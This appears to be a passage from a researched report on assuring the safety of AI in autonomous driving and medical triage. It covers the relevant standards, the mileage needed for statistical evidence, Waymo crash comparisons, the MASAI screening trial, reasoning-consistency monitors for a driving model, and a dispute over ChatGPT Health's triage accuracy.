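ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. In the introduction, ISO says that AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so the document concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument (much the same thing as a safety case) for each project. Developers have to re-evaluate the argument periodically while the cars are in use, and the document also covers validating and approving a model again after retraining. The guidance also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, which would include a learned runtime monitor.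 The first edition, from December 2024, is still current, but ISO lists it as due for revision.

UL 4600 deals most directly with safety cases. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It gives long lists of items, and according to the scope text on GlobalSpec, developers must consider every one and argue that the risk is acceptable. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for object tracking, the function that failed in Tempe.

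UL describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. When the standard first appeared, The Robot Report noted that it set no pass/fail criteria for safety and no benchmarks for road testing. A developer will probably have to choose their own limit on the flip rate and defend it.

The quality of the review therefore matters a lot. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that UL 4600 requires an independent assessment but allows a company employee to do it, although Koopman encourages using an outside firm. A company that complies gets no special certificate and doesn't have to announce its compliance, so the public may never learn how hard anyone looked for flaws in the argument.

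### How many miles a safety record needs

Supporters of outcome evidence want to check the argument against what happens on the road. This is difficult because deaths are rare per mile. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of such a record is about e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

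e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

To show a death rate below 1.2 per 100 million miles, the fleet therefore needs to drive 3 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

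One death raises the requirement from 250 million miles to about 395 million, and two raise it to about 525 million. A good car can easily fail the test, because even with a true fatality rate half the human one, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths.

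Injuries are much more common, so a fleet can gather useful evidence about them far sooner. That is why the published comparisons are mostly about injuries.

### Updates during the count

These calculations assume that the car stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 125 million miles without a death, receives a software update and drives another 125 million without one. The combined record gives an upper bound of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, but the new version's record alone gives an upper bound of 2.4. Using the combined figure for the new version assumes that the update did not make the car more dangerous.

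Waymo mostly combines all its driverless miles. It argues that this is common in vehicle safety research, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data would reduce statistical power. This approach is reasonable for measuring the company's overall effect on safety, but it gives weaker evidence about the safety of newly released software.

Waymo is accumulating miles faster, which helps somewhat. Its total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace, a single software version would still need about 15 months to cover 250 million miles, and Waymo is unlikely to leave its software unchanged for that long.

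*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggests asking how much the driving adds to developers' existing confidence. Suppose that before release they see a 90% chance that the fatality rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it is 2. After 100 million miles without a death, they can be about 98% sure of the lower rate. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 86%.

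Component tests help to justify the starting figure. After an update, tests that compare the old and new versions can also help to justify relying on the old version's miles. But an overconfident developer may set the starting figure too high, and a short record will do little to correct the mistake.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

The largest published comparison comes from Waymo itself. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, it reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about three instead of an expected 58). The reduction in injury crashes has changed little as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study by Waymo researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles.

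These figures do not establish a death rate. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Companies had to report even trivial bumps that most people would never report to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash.

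That left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there. The table compares the injury figures from the two sources.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
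| All areas, driverless cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| All areas, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| All areas, reduction | 82% | 81% |
| San Francisco, driverless cars | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| San Francisco, human drivers | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| San Francisco, reduction | 90% | 76% |

The overall reductions are almost identical, but the underlying rates differ. Waymo's figure for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times that of Teoh and colleagues. Part of the difference is that Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police, which multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the wider urban area, including Oakland. The two analyses also cover different years and use different rules for counting Waymo's own crashes. The large reduction is fairly convincing because it appears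 in both analyses despite these differences, but its exact size in any one city is less so.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers generally. Compared with newer cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so the study was not fully independent. Teoh and colleagues chose their own method, but they also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions.

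Some results are much less certain than the headline figures. In the IIHS data, Waymo cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data are compatible with a rate much lower or much higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's newer and larger dataset has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

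The lack of deaths in the IIHS data is also weak evidence. In the same areas, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because each vehicle in a crash counts separately. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

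Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Empty cars can't explain most of the benefit, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and its own cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

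We can infer little from this about other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that these companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates cannot be calculated.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

Medical researchers can test a whole service more directly by randomly assigning patients to it. The Swedish MASAI trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had their mammograms read by the standard two radiologists. For the other half, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

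The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not find them and before the next one is due. This is a good measure of harm, because it includes cancers that the AI and the radiologists both missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reading, report these results:

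| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than screening without AI, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes a 12% reduction, but the difference was only about 11 women and could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

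Earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), also showed a 44% lower reading workload for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. Together, these results are strong evidence that the AI was a useful part of the service, however much its scores might have varied between two images of the same breast.

The result may not carry over to other hospitals. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening that had reported results at the time. A hospital with a different scanner, or with a threshold set as badly as the one in the London screening study, could not assume it would do as well.

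### Failures that an average can hide

Critics object that a good average can coexist with a serious fault. Suppose a software fault makes injury crashes ten times as likely in a situation that accounts for 0.1% of driving. The overall rate would rise by only 0.9%. Waymo's cars have had about 180 injury crashes, so the fault would add one or two, too few to notice in the total. But people who are often in that situation, such as children boarding a school bus, would face ten times the risk there.

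Software faults can also cluster. A bad update can reach every car in a fleet within days, and one foggy morning could cause the same mistake in hundreds of them. The 3/n rule assumes failures are independent, so a long record from clear weather may make a fleet look safer than it is.

The most serious objection is that outcome data arrive only after the public has faced the risk. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would kill three people on average while driving the 250 million miles needed to check its safety. In medicine the delay is also long. Gommers and colleagues published their results in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, and by then hospitals may have been using newer versions of the AI.

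People who combine outcomes with component evidence accept much of this. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, and that developers would need other methods. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, then uses crash data to check whether that process works. Testing one rare situation before release can reveal a fault that the average would hide. The combination still isn't foolproof, since Waymo's process let through the update that led to its first school-bus recall.

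Developers can also count events that are more common than injuries, such as illegal passes of a school bus, hard braking or a person's label changing while they are in the car's path. Under the 3/n rule, showing that such an event happens less than once per 100,000 miles takes only 300,000 miles without one, which Waymo's fleet covers in less than a day. But a low count is reassuring only if the event is a good predictor of injuries, which has not yet been shown for label changes.

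## Whether inconsistency is a sign of danger

Metamorphic tests and many runtime monitors are based on the assumption that a model is more likely to be wrong, or about to cause harm, when its outputs disagree. Critics reply that a model can repeat the same dangerous mistake every time, or vary harmlessly. Each view is right about some cases, so the usefulness of inconsistency as a warning sign depends on how often each kind of case occurs.

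### Four combinations

In the table below, "acceptable" means that every output would lead to a reasonable action, even if the outputs differ.

| | Driving example | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and acceptable | The model's reasoning is to change lanes because traffic ahead is slow and there is a gap, and its path does so | A model classes two photographs of a harmless mole as harmless |
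| Consistent and wrong | A detector misses a real car ahead for about 16 seconds | A chatbot puts chest tightness down to anxiety each time a patient with heart disease asks |
| Inconsistent but acceptable | A car plans to pass a parked van with a gap of 1.4 m, then 1.5 m | A chatbot advises seeing a doctor today, then tomorrow, when either is soon enough |
| Inconsistent and wrong | The car ahead vanishes from the detector's output for half a second, then counts as a new object | A model scores two photographs of the same precancerous cervix 0.01 and 0.98 |

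*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of perception software with the correct labels in two public driving datasets, and calculates how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error.

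Some of the errors that did matter were steady. In one recording, the software tracked a nonexistent object about 20 m ahead for 19 seconds. A car that braked for it as the calculation assumes would have slowed by 7.2 m/s. A check for flickering labels would probably have missed both this object and the undetected car.

The example of the vanishing car comes from highway driving simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025). When the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the control software treated it as a new object when it reappeared and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The automated car crashed in 27.3% of runs. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe.

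### Driving plans that contradict their reasoning

The most direct evidence on driving comes from *Drive the Thoughts*, in which Yu, Feng and Elbaum ran NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 model in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. They collected 150 pairs, each consisting of the model's reasoning and its path for the next 6.4 seconds. They chose the pairs for variety, so the percentages below do not describe ordinary traffic.

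They first judged the reasoning without looking at the path. It counted as reliable if it described the scene accurately, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a sensible reason for it. Of the 150 cases, 50 failed. In 43 of these, the images did not support the description, as when the model kept its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. In the other seven, the proposed manoeuvre was unsafe, such as nudging left toward an oncoming car. The reasoning was reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes.

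For the 100 reliable cases, the researchers judged whether the path matched the stated manoeuvre and, separately, whether following it would create a hazard.

| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path contradicts the reasoning | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| Path matches the reasoning | 2 | 72 | 3% |

If inconsistency and danger were unrelated, the chance of at least seven of the nine unsafe paths being contradictory would be about 1 in 1,000. The size of the effect is much less certain, because with so few cases, the true share of contradictory paths that are unsafe could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 46%. One person labelled most of the pairs. A second person agreed on consistency and safety in all ten cases that both labelled, but in a later set of hazardous scenes they agreed on consistency in only 14 of 18.

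Whether inconsistency signals danger also depends on whether the reasoning is reliable. Reliable reasoning describes a safe manoeuvre, so a path that departs from it can't be assumed safe. But if the reasoning proposes moving toward an oncoming car, a path that contradicts it may well be safer. In the simulator, people identified the reliable reasoning by hand, which isn't possible while a car is being driven.

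### The lane-aware monitor

To find contradictions automatically, the researchers gave the reasoning and the path to a second model, called the judge, which scored their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. In a basic version, the judge received positions measured from the direction the car was facing at the start. On a bend, a car that simply follows the road then appears to move sideways. The lane-aware monitor corrects for this as follows:

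1. Use a detailed map to list the routes the car could follow from where it is.
2. Measure how far each planned position lies from the centre of the lane on each route, and choose the route with the smallest sum of squared distances.
3. Give the judge the distances from that lane's centre, along with the original positions.

In one case, the model's reasoning was to nudge left around a bin, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent right. The car moved from 0.96 m right of the lane's centre to 0.54 m left of it, so the path did match the reasoning. The judge wrongly flagged this path with the basic version but not with the lane-aware version.

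The table shows the results for four judges. "Basic" means positions only, and "lane" means the lane-aware version.

| Judge | Contradictions flagged, of 26 (basic / lane) | Matching pairs flagged, of 74 (basic / lane) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 / 21 | 15 / 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 / 21 | 16 / 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 / 23 | 28 / 16 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 / 23 | 28 / 22 |

With every judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe paths that contradicted the reasoning. With Opus 5.5, seven of its 25 alarms (28%) concerned an unsafe path. A better judge could hardly raise that share, because flagging all 26 contradictions and nothing else would give 27%. Most of the false alarms about safety come from real contradictions that are harmless.

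That is still better than the simple monitors used for comparison. One raised an alarm whenever another road user was in the area the car could reach within two seconds. It flagged four of the nine unsafe paths and 33 of the 91 safe ones.

Speed is another problem. Alpamayo makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Jev was almost fast enough, at about 0.1 seconds per check, but it raised the most false alarms. DeepSeek took 3.75 seconds, long enough for the car to make dozens of new plans.

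The other two unsafe paths matched their reasoning, as did five of the 15 unsafe paths that the researchers picked from hazardous scenes. A monitor that checks only for mismatches between reasoning and path can't catch these cases. For example, a car can change lanes as its reasoning describes and still cut in too close to someone.

### More consistent models and medical mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that more consistent models made more of the mistakes in a set of known medical errors. One might expect the opposite if inconsistency is a warning sign.

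The researchers measured consistency by having a model produce something and then judge what it produced, rather than by calculating a flip rate. In one of the 12 tests, the model writes an invalid example of a concept and later has to answer whether the example is invalid. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

They then used a collection of 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes in AI medical advice, with a record of which ones each model repeated. In one, a patient's seizures had increased from about one a month to one or two a week. The model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", but the patient needed help that day.

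More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on a medical exam. The estimated coefficient on consistency was 1.116, so a one-standard-deviation rise in consistency (0.21) was associated with about 26% higher odds of repeating a mistake (e^(1.116 × 0.21) ≈ 1.26).

The link between consistency and error rate holds between models, but not between medical topics within the same model. The within-model coefficient fell to 0.147, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A hospital therefore could not compare a model's consistency on seizures and on chest pain to predict which topic it would get wrong more often.

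Even the link between models is fairly fragile. The analysis covers 440 combinations of model and topic, which implies only about nine models. Much of the result depends on one test, in which a model writes an incomplete explanation and then judges whether it is incomplete. Without that test, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). In at least half of the tests, the consistent answer is "yes", so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would score well. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

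So the study is only weak evidence that consistency makes a model worse, but it is a good reason not to choose a medical model by its consistency. In the triage experiments, the model least affected by rewording was also the least accurate on the original cases. These findings don't contradict the Alpamayo result, because comparing models is a different task from deciding which of one model's outputs to distrust.

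### From recorded images to a moving car

Many tests of driving models are offline, or "open-loop". The model receives recorded images, and its outputs don't affect what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the model's outputs control the car, which changes the next image. If faults found offline rarely cause trouble in a closed loop, many of the inconsistencies that testers report may not matter.

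*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons why offline test results can disagree with driving performance. An offline test covers only situations that the human driver got into, often penalises a different but equally good path, and usually leaves out how other drivers would react. Errors can also accumulate. At 20 m/s, a car that points 1° off course drifts sideways by about 0.35 m each second, or 1.4 m in four seconds if nothing corrects it. In an offline test, each new image comes from the human's correct position, so the drift never builds up.

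Other errors disappear before they do any harm. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 100 simulated drives that had gone normally and added random errors to one part of the software at a time. The table shows the share of drives that then failed, with the maximum error size in brackets.

| Output with added errors | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
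| Detected objects' positions and sizes | 3% (10%) | 6% (20%) | 19% (50%) |
| Other road users' predicted paths | 1% (0.1 m) | 17% (0.5 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| The car's own planned path | 3% (0.1 m) | 15% (0.2 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

The later steps compensated for most of the detection errors. But random errors partly cancel out from one moment to the next, and a real detector's errors may not. A detector that always places cars too far away could be more dangerous than one whose errors vary widely.

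The danger also depends on which object the error concerns. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. Missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2. When the software missed or invented the first car in the crossing traffic, the odds were 6.1 times as high as normal. When the error concerned the third car, the odds were about a quarter of normal, probably because of the timing in that scene.

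In these experiments, researchers inserted errors on purpose. Others have compared systems' offline scores with how well they drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for systems tested both offline and while driving. It used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

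The usual offline score is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. Across seven systems, its correlation with the closed-loop driving score was −0.36. The correlation should be negative, since a smaller distance should mean better driving, but this one was too weak to distinguish from chance. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score.

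A newer offline score, from a benchmark called NAVSIM, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. In simplified form, it is:

score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12

N measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, D whether it stays on the drivable area, T the time left before a possible collision, C comfort and P progress along the route. Causing a collision therefore reduces the score for that scene to zero, however well the car did otherwise.

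The 0.90 correlation is with a closed-loop driving score that also penalises slow driving, so it doesn't establish an equally strong correlation with crashes. Progress predicted the score much better (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45). SafeDrive had the best offline safety results but ranked only fifth of the eight systems in closed-loop driving, which the researchers attribute to its caution.

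*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) comes closer to that. It reports a strong correlation between collisions in simulation and a detection score that accounts for whether each predicted box fully covers the real object from the car's viewpoint. This supports the critics' point that an offline test has to count the right errors.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) reported that large offline errors always led to severe safety violations when the model drove, but that offline testing missed many other violations. Developers should therefore take large offline errors seriously, but they can't infer much from their absence.

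None of these comparisons measures inconsistency itself. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar come closest in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025). They tested 82 versions of a driving model in simulation and gave more weight to offline errors on images where the model's output varied. They measured this variation by running each image through the model several times with Monte Carlo dropout. The weighted score had a correlation of 0.69 with driving quality, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier offline score. Measuring variation across separate models instead of with dropout raised the correlation to 0.80.

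So variation seems to provide information that the size of the error doesn't. But the method needs the right answer for every image, so it can't serve as a live monitor. Also, some of the 82 versions were the same network with parts switched off at random, which might make variation look more informative than it would be across separately built systems. On longer outdoor routes with a small remote-controlled car, the unweighted error predicted the driving score slightly better.

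### Majority votes and shared errors

One response to inconsistency is to ask a model the same question several times and use the most common answer. This makes the output more stable. It also improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right, but makes a wrong answer more likely on questions it usually gets wrong.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. On each attempt, it has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 10% chance of answering a hard one correctly. If it makes five independent attempts at each question, the chance that at least three are right is 99.1% for an easy question and 0.9% for a hard one.

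| Answers per vote | Accuracy | Agreement between two separate votes | Hard questions answered correctly, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 82.0% | 20 |
| 5 | 79.5% | 98.3% | 2 |
| 25 | 80.0% | 100.0% | 0 |

Agreement rises to nearly 100% while accuracy stops at 80%, so checking for disagreement no longer reveals the remaining 200 errors. The shared bias remains, as it did with the averaged robot actions.

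Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models made highly correlated errors, so models that all agree may share a bias. In a triage service, five models could all miss the urgency of a symptom that is rarely described as urgent in their training material.

Votes over time have a further problem. The situation changes between them, so older plans may have been consistent when the current one is not, or the reverse. *Drive the Thoughts* tested a rule that raised an alarm when the judge had flagged at least three of the last five plans. Compared with judging only the current plan, this rule caught fewer contradictions (68%, down from 88%), and fewer of its alarms were correct (47%, down from 58%). A rule requiring two flags in a row caught only 60% of contradictions, but 88% of its alarms were correct.

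It seems better to keep the individual answers than to report only the majority answer. A doctor could then treat a five-to-zero vote differently from a three-to-two vote, although neither proves that the majority is right.

### The strength of the warning

One way to measure the strength of a warning is to divide its rate in dangerous cases by its rate in safe ones. A ratio of 1 means the warning carries no information. In the Alpamayo study, 78% of unsafe paths contradicted the model's reasoning, compared with 21% of safe ones, for a ratio of 3.7. The table gives the same ratio for three of the earlier experiments on testing and monitoring, counting a failed task as "dangerous" for the robot arms.

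| Outputs compared | Disagreement in bad cases | Disagreement in good cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rover's steering for an image and its mirror image, second track, altered camera images | 65% | 10% | 6.5 |
| Alpamayo's reasoning and path | 78% | 21% | 3.7 |
| A robot arm's paths before and after a changed input, 0.2 m tolerance | 59% | 40% | 1.5 |
| A robot arm's plans under reworded instructions, first five steps | 80% | 68% | 1.2 |

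The figures come from small or artificial tests, so their ranking matters more than their exact values. Inconsistency appears to be the strongest sign of danger when the two outputs must be related in a clear way, like the outputs for an image and its mirror image, and the weakest when a robot can do the same job in many ways. It should also be a stronger sign when the difference is large and concerns something in the car's path.

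The ratio also shows how much a warning should raise the estimated risk. Multiplying the odds of danger by 3.7 raises a 9% risk to 27%, which would justify checking a scan again or approaching a junction more slowly. But if only one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, the same warning raises the risk to 0.4%, so most alarms on the road would be false.

Agreement also provides only limited reassurance. In the Alpamayo study, 22% of unsafe paths and 79% of safe ones matched their reasoning, so a match multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.28. That lowers a 9% risk to 3%, which is still far too high for a car that makes ten plans a second.

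## Whether test conditions match real use

When a model's output changes in an experiment, the cause may be the model or the experiment. A chatbot may give worse advice when it has to answer with a single letter, which few patients would ask for, and a detector may miss a pedestrian in computer-generated fog but not in real fog. A simplified test can also hide a weakness that would appear with real patients or on real roads. In 2026, researchers disagreed about which of these had happened in a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health-advice service for the public.

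### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and reported about 40 million daily users within weeks, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Two days after the launch, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing the service's triage advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient passed on a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". They tested 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, for a total of 960 responses.

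Every message ended with the same instructions for ChatGPT Health to explain its answer briefly, choose one of four letters and give a confidence score, using only the information in the message. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions. Three physicians decided which letter was right. They accepted two neighbouring letters for half of the cases, and the table covers the other half.

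| Right answer | Cases | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The last row drew most of the attention. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios".

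### Four cases behind the headline figure

The 64 responses come from only four cases, each with 16 variants. The cases cover two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin), each with and without test results. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 13 of 16 variants with test results and 15 of 16 without. For ketoacidosis, the counts were 5 with test results and 0 without.

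If the 64 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the under-triage rate would run from about 39% to 64%. But the variants of a case are nearly identical, so it is safer to treat each case as one observation. The four rates are 81%, 94%, 31% and 0%:

- Mean: 51.6%
- Standard deviation: 43.7 points
- Standard error: 43.7 / √4 ≈ 21.9 points
- Margin of error: 3.18 × 21.9 ≈ 70 points

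The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only four observations. A margin of 70 points on either side covers every possible rate. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT Health usually under-triaged this asthma patient under these instructions, but very little about emergencies in general.

The under-triage rate also depends on which emergencies are tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. That isn't a good estimate for emergencies in general either, because textbook cases are probably easier than the ones real patients are unsure about.

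Physicians disagreed about the right answer for the asthma patient, who had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times but could still speak in full sentences. The three physicians, following guidelines, considered this an emergency, but a physician who took part in the later re-evaluation did not. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses, so the headline figure depends heavily on who is right.

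### One letter or a full answer

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) carried out the re-evaluation in two parts. In the first, they used language models to help write 17 new scenarios, then tested five leading models of the time on them. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the models received ordinary patient messages and could answer freely.

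In their asthma scenario, the researchers changed only the answer format and ran each version 25 times per model. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it in every run. Two Claude models did so in both formats. The answer format therefore caused most or all of the failures in this scenario for three of the five models.

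In the second part, which gave a different result, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original 60 cases through six models, without the misleading remarks or obstacles to care. They also had a language model rewrite each case as a patient might put it. When the models answered in free text, two of the six also acted as judges and converted every answer to a letter.

| Patient's message | Answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases | Asthma without test results: sent to emergency |
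|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original format, with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% | 4 of 12 |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% | 1 of 6 |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% | 0 of 12 |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% | 2 of 12 |

Patient-style messages with free-text answers now did slightly worse than the original prompt. The contrast was sharpest for asthma, where free text raised three models to 100% on the scenario that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, but reduced emergency recommendations to zero on the original case without test results. An earlier version of their paper argued that natural conversation fixes the models' triage, but they now say their evidence doesn't support this as a general claim.

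Other research also suggests that restricting how a model can answer sometimes improves its answers and sometimes makes them worse. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* describes an audit of 250 answers from five chatbots, in which open-ended questions led to far more highly problematic answers than closed ones. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 cases through three small open models. Choosing a letter instead of answering in free text raised one Gemma model's accuracy by 10 percentage points and lowered a smaller Gemma model's by about 17.

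That study also examined the models' internal activity. Using the activity recorded while a model read the patient's message, a simple classifier could separate emergencies from other cases almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00). The answer format could not affect this result, because these models read from left to right and the answer instructions came after the message. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter, which suggests that a model can encode that a case is an emergency and still lose some of that information when it has to answer with a letter.

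### Turning advice into a score

The 50% under-triage rate in free text does not confirm the original study's result, because many of the answers counted as under-triage advised more urgent care than their scores implied. All the answers that the judges scored too low got a C ("within 24–48 hours"). For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often gave this advice a C. About 60% of all free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report.

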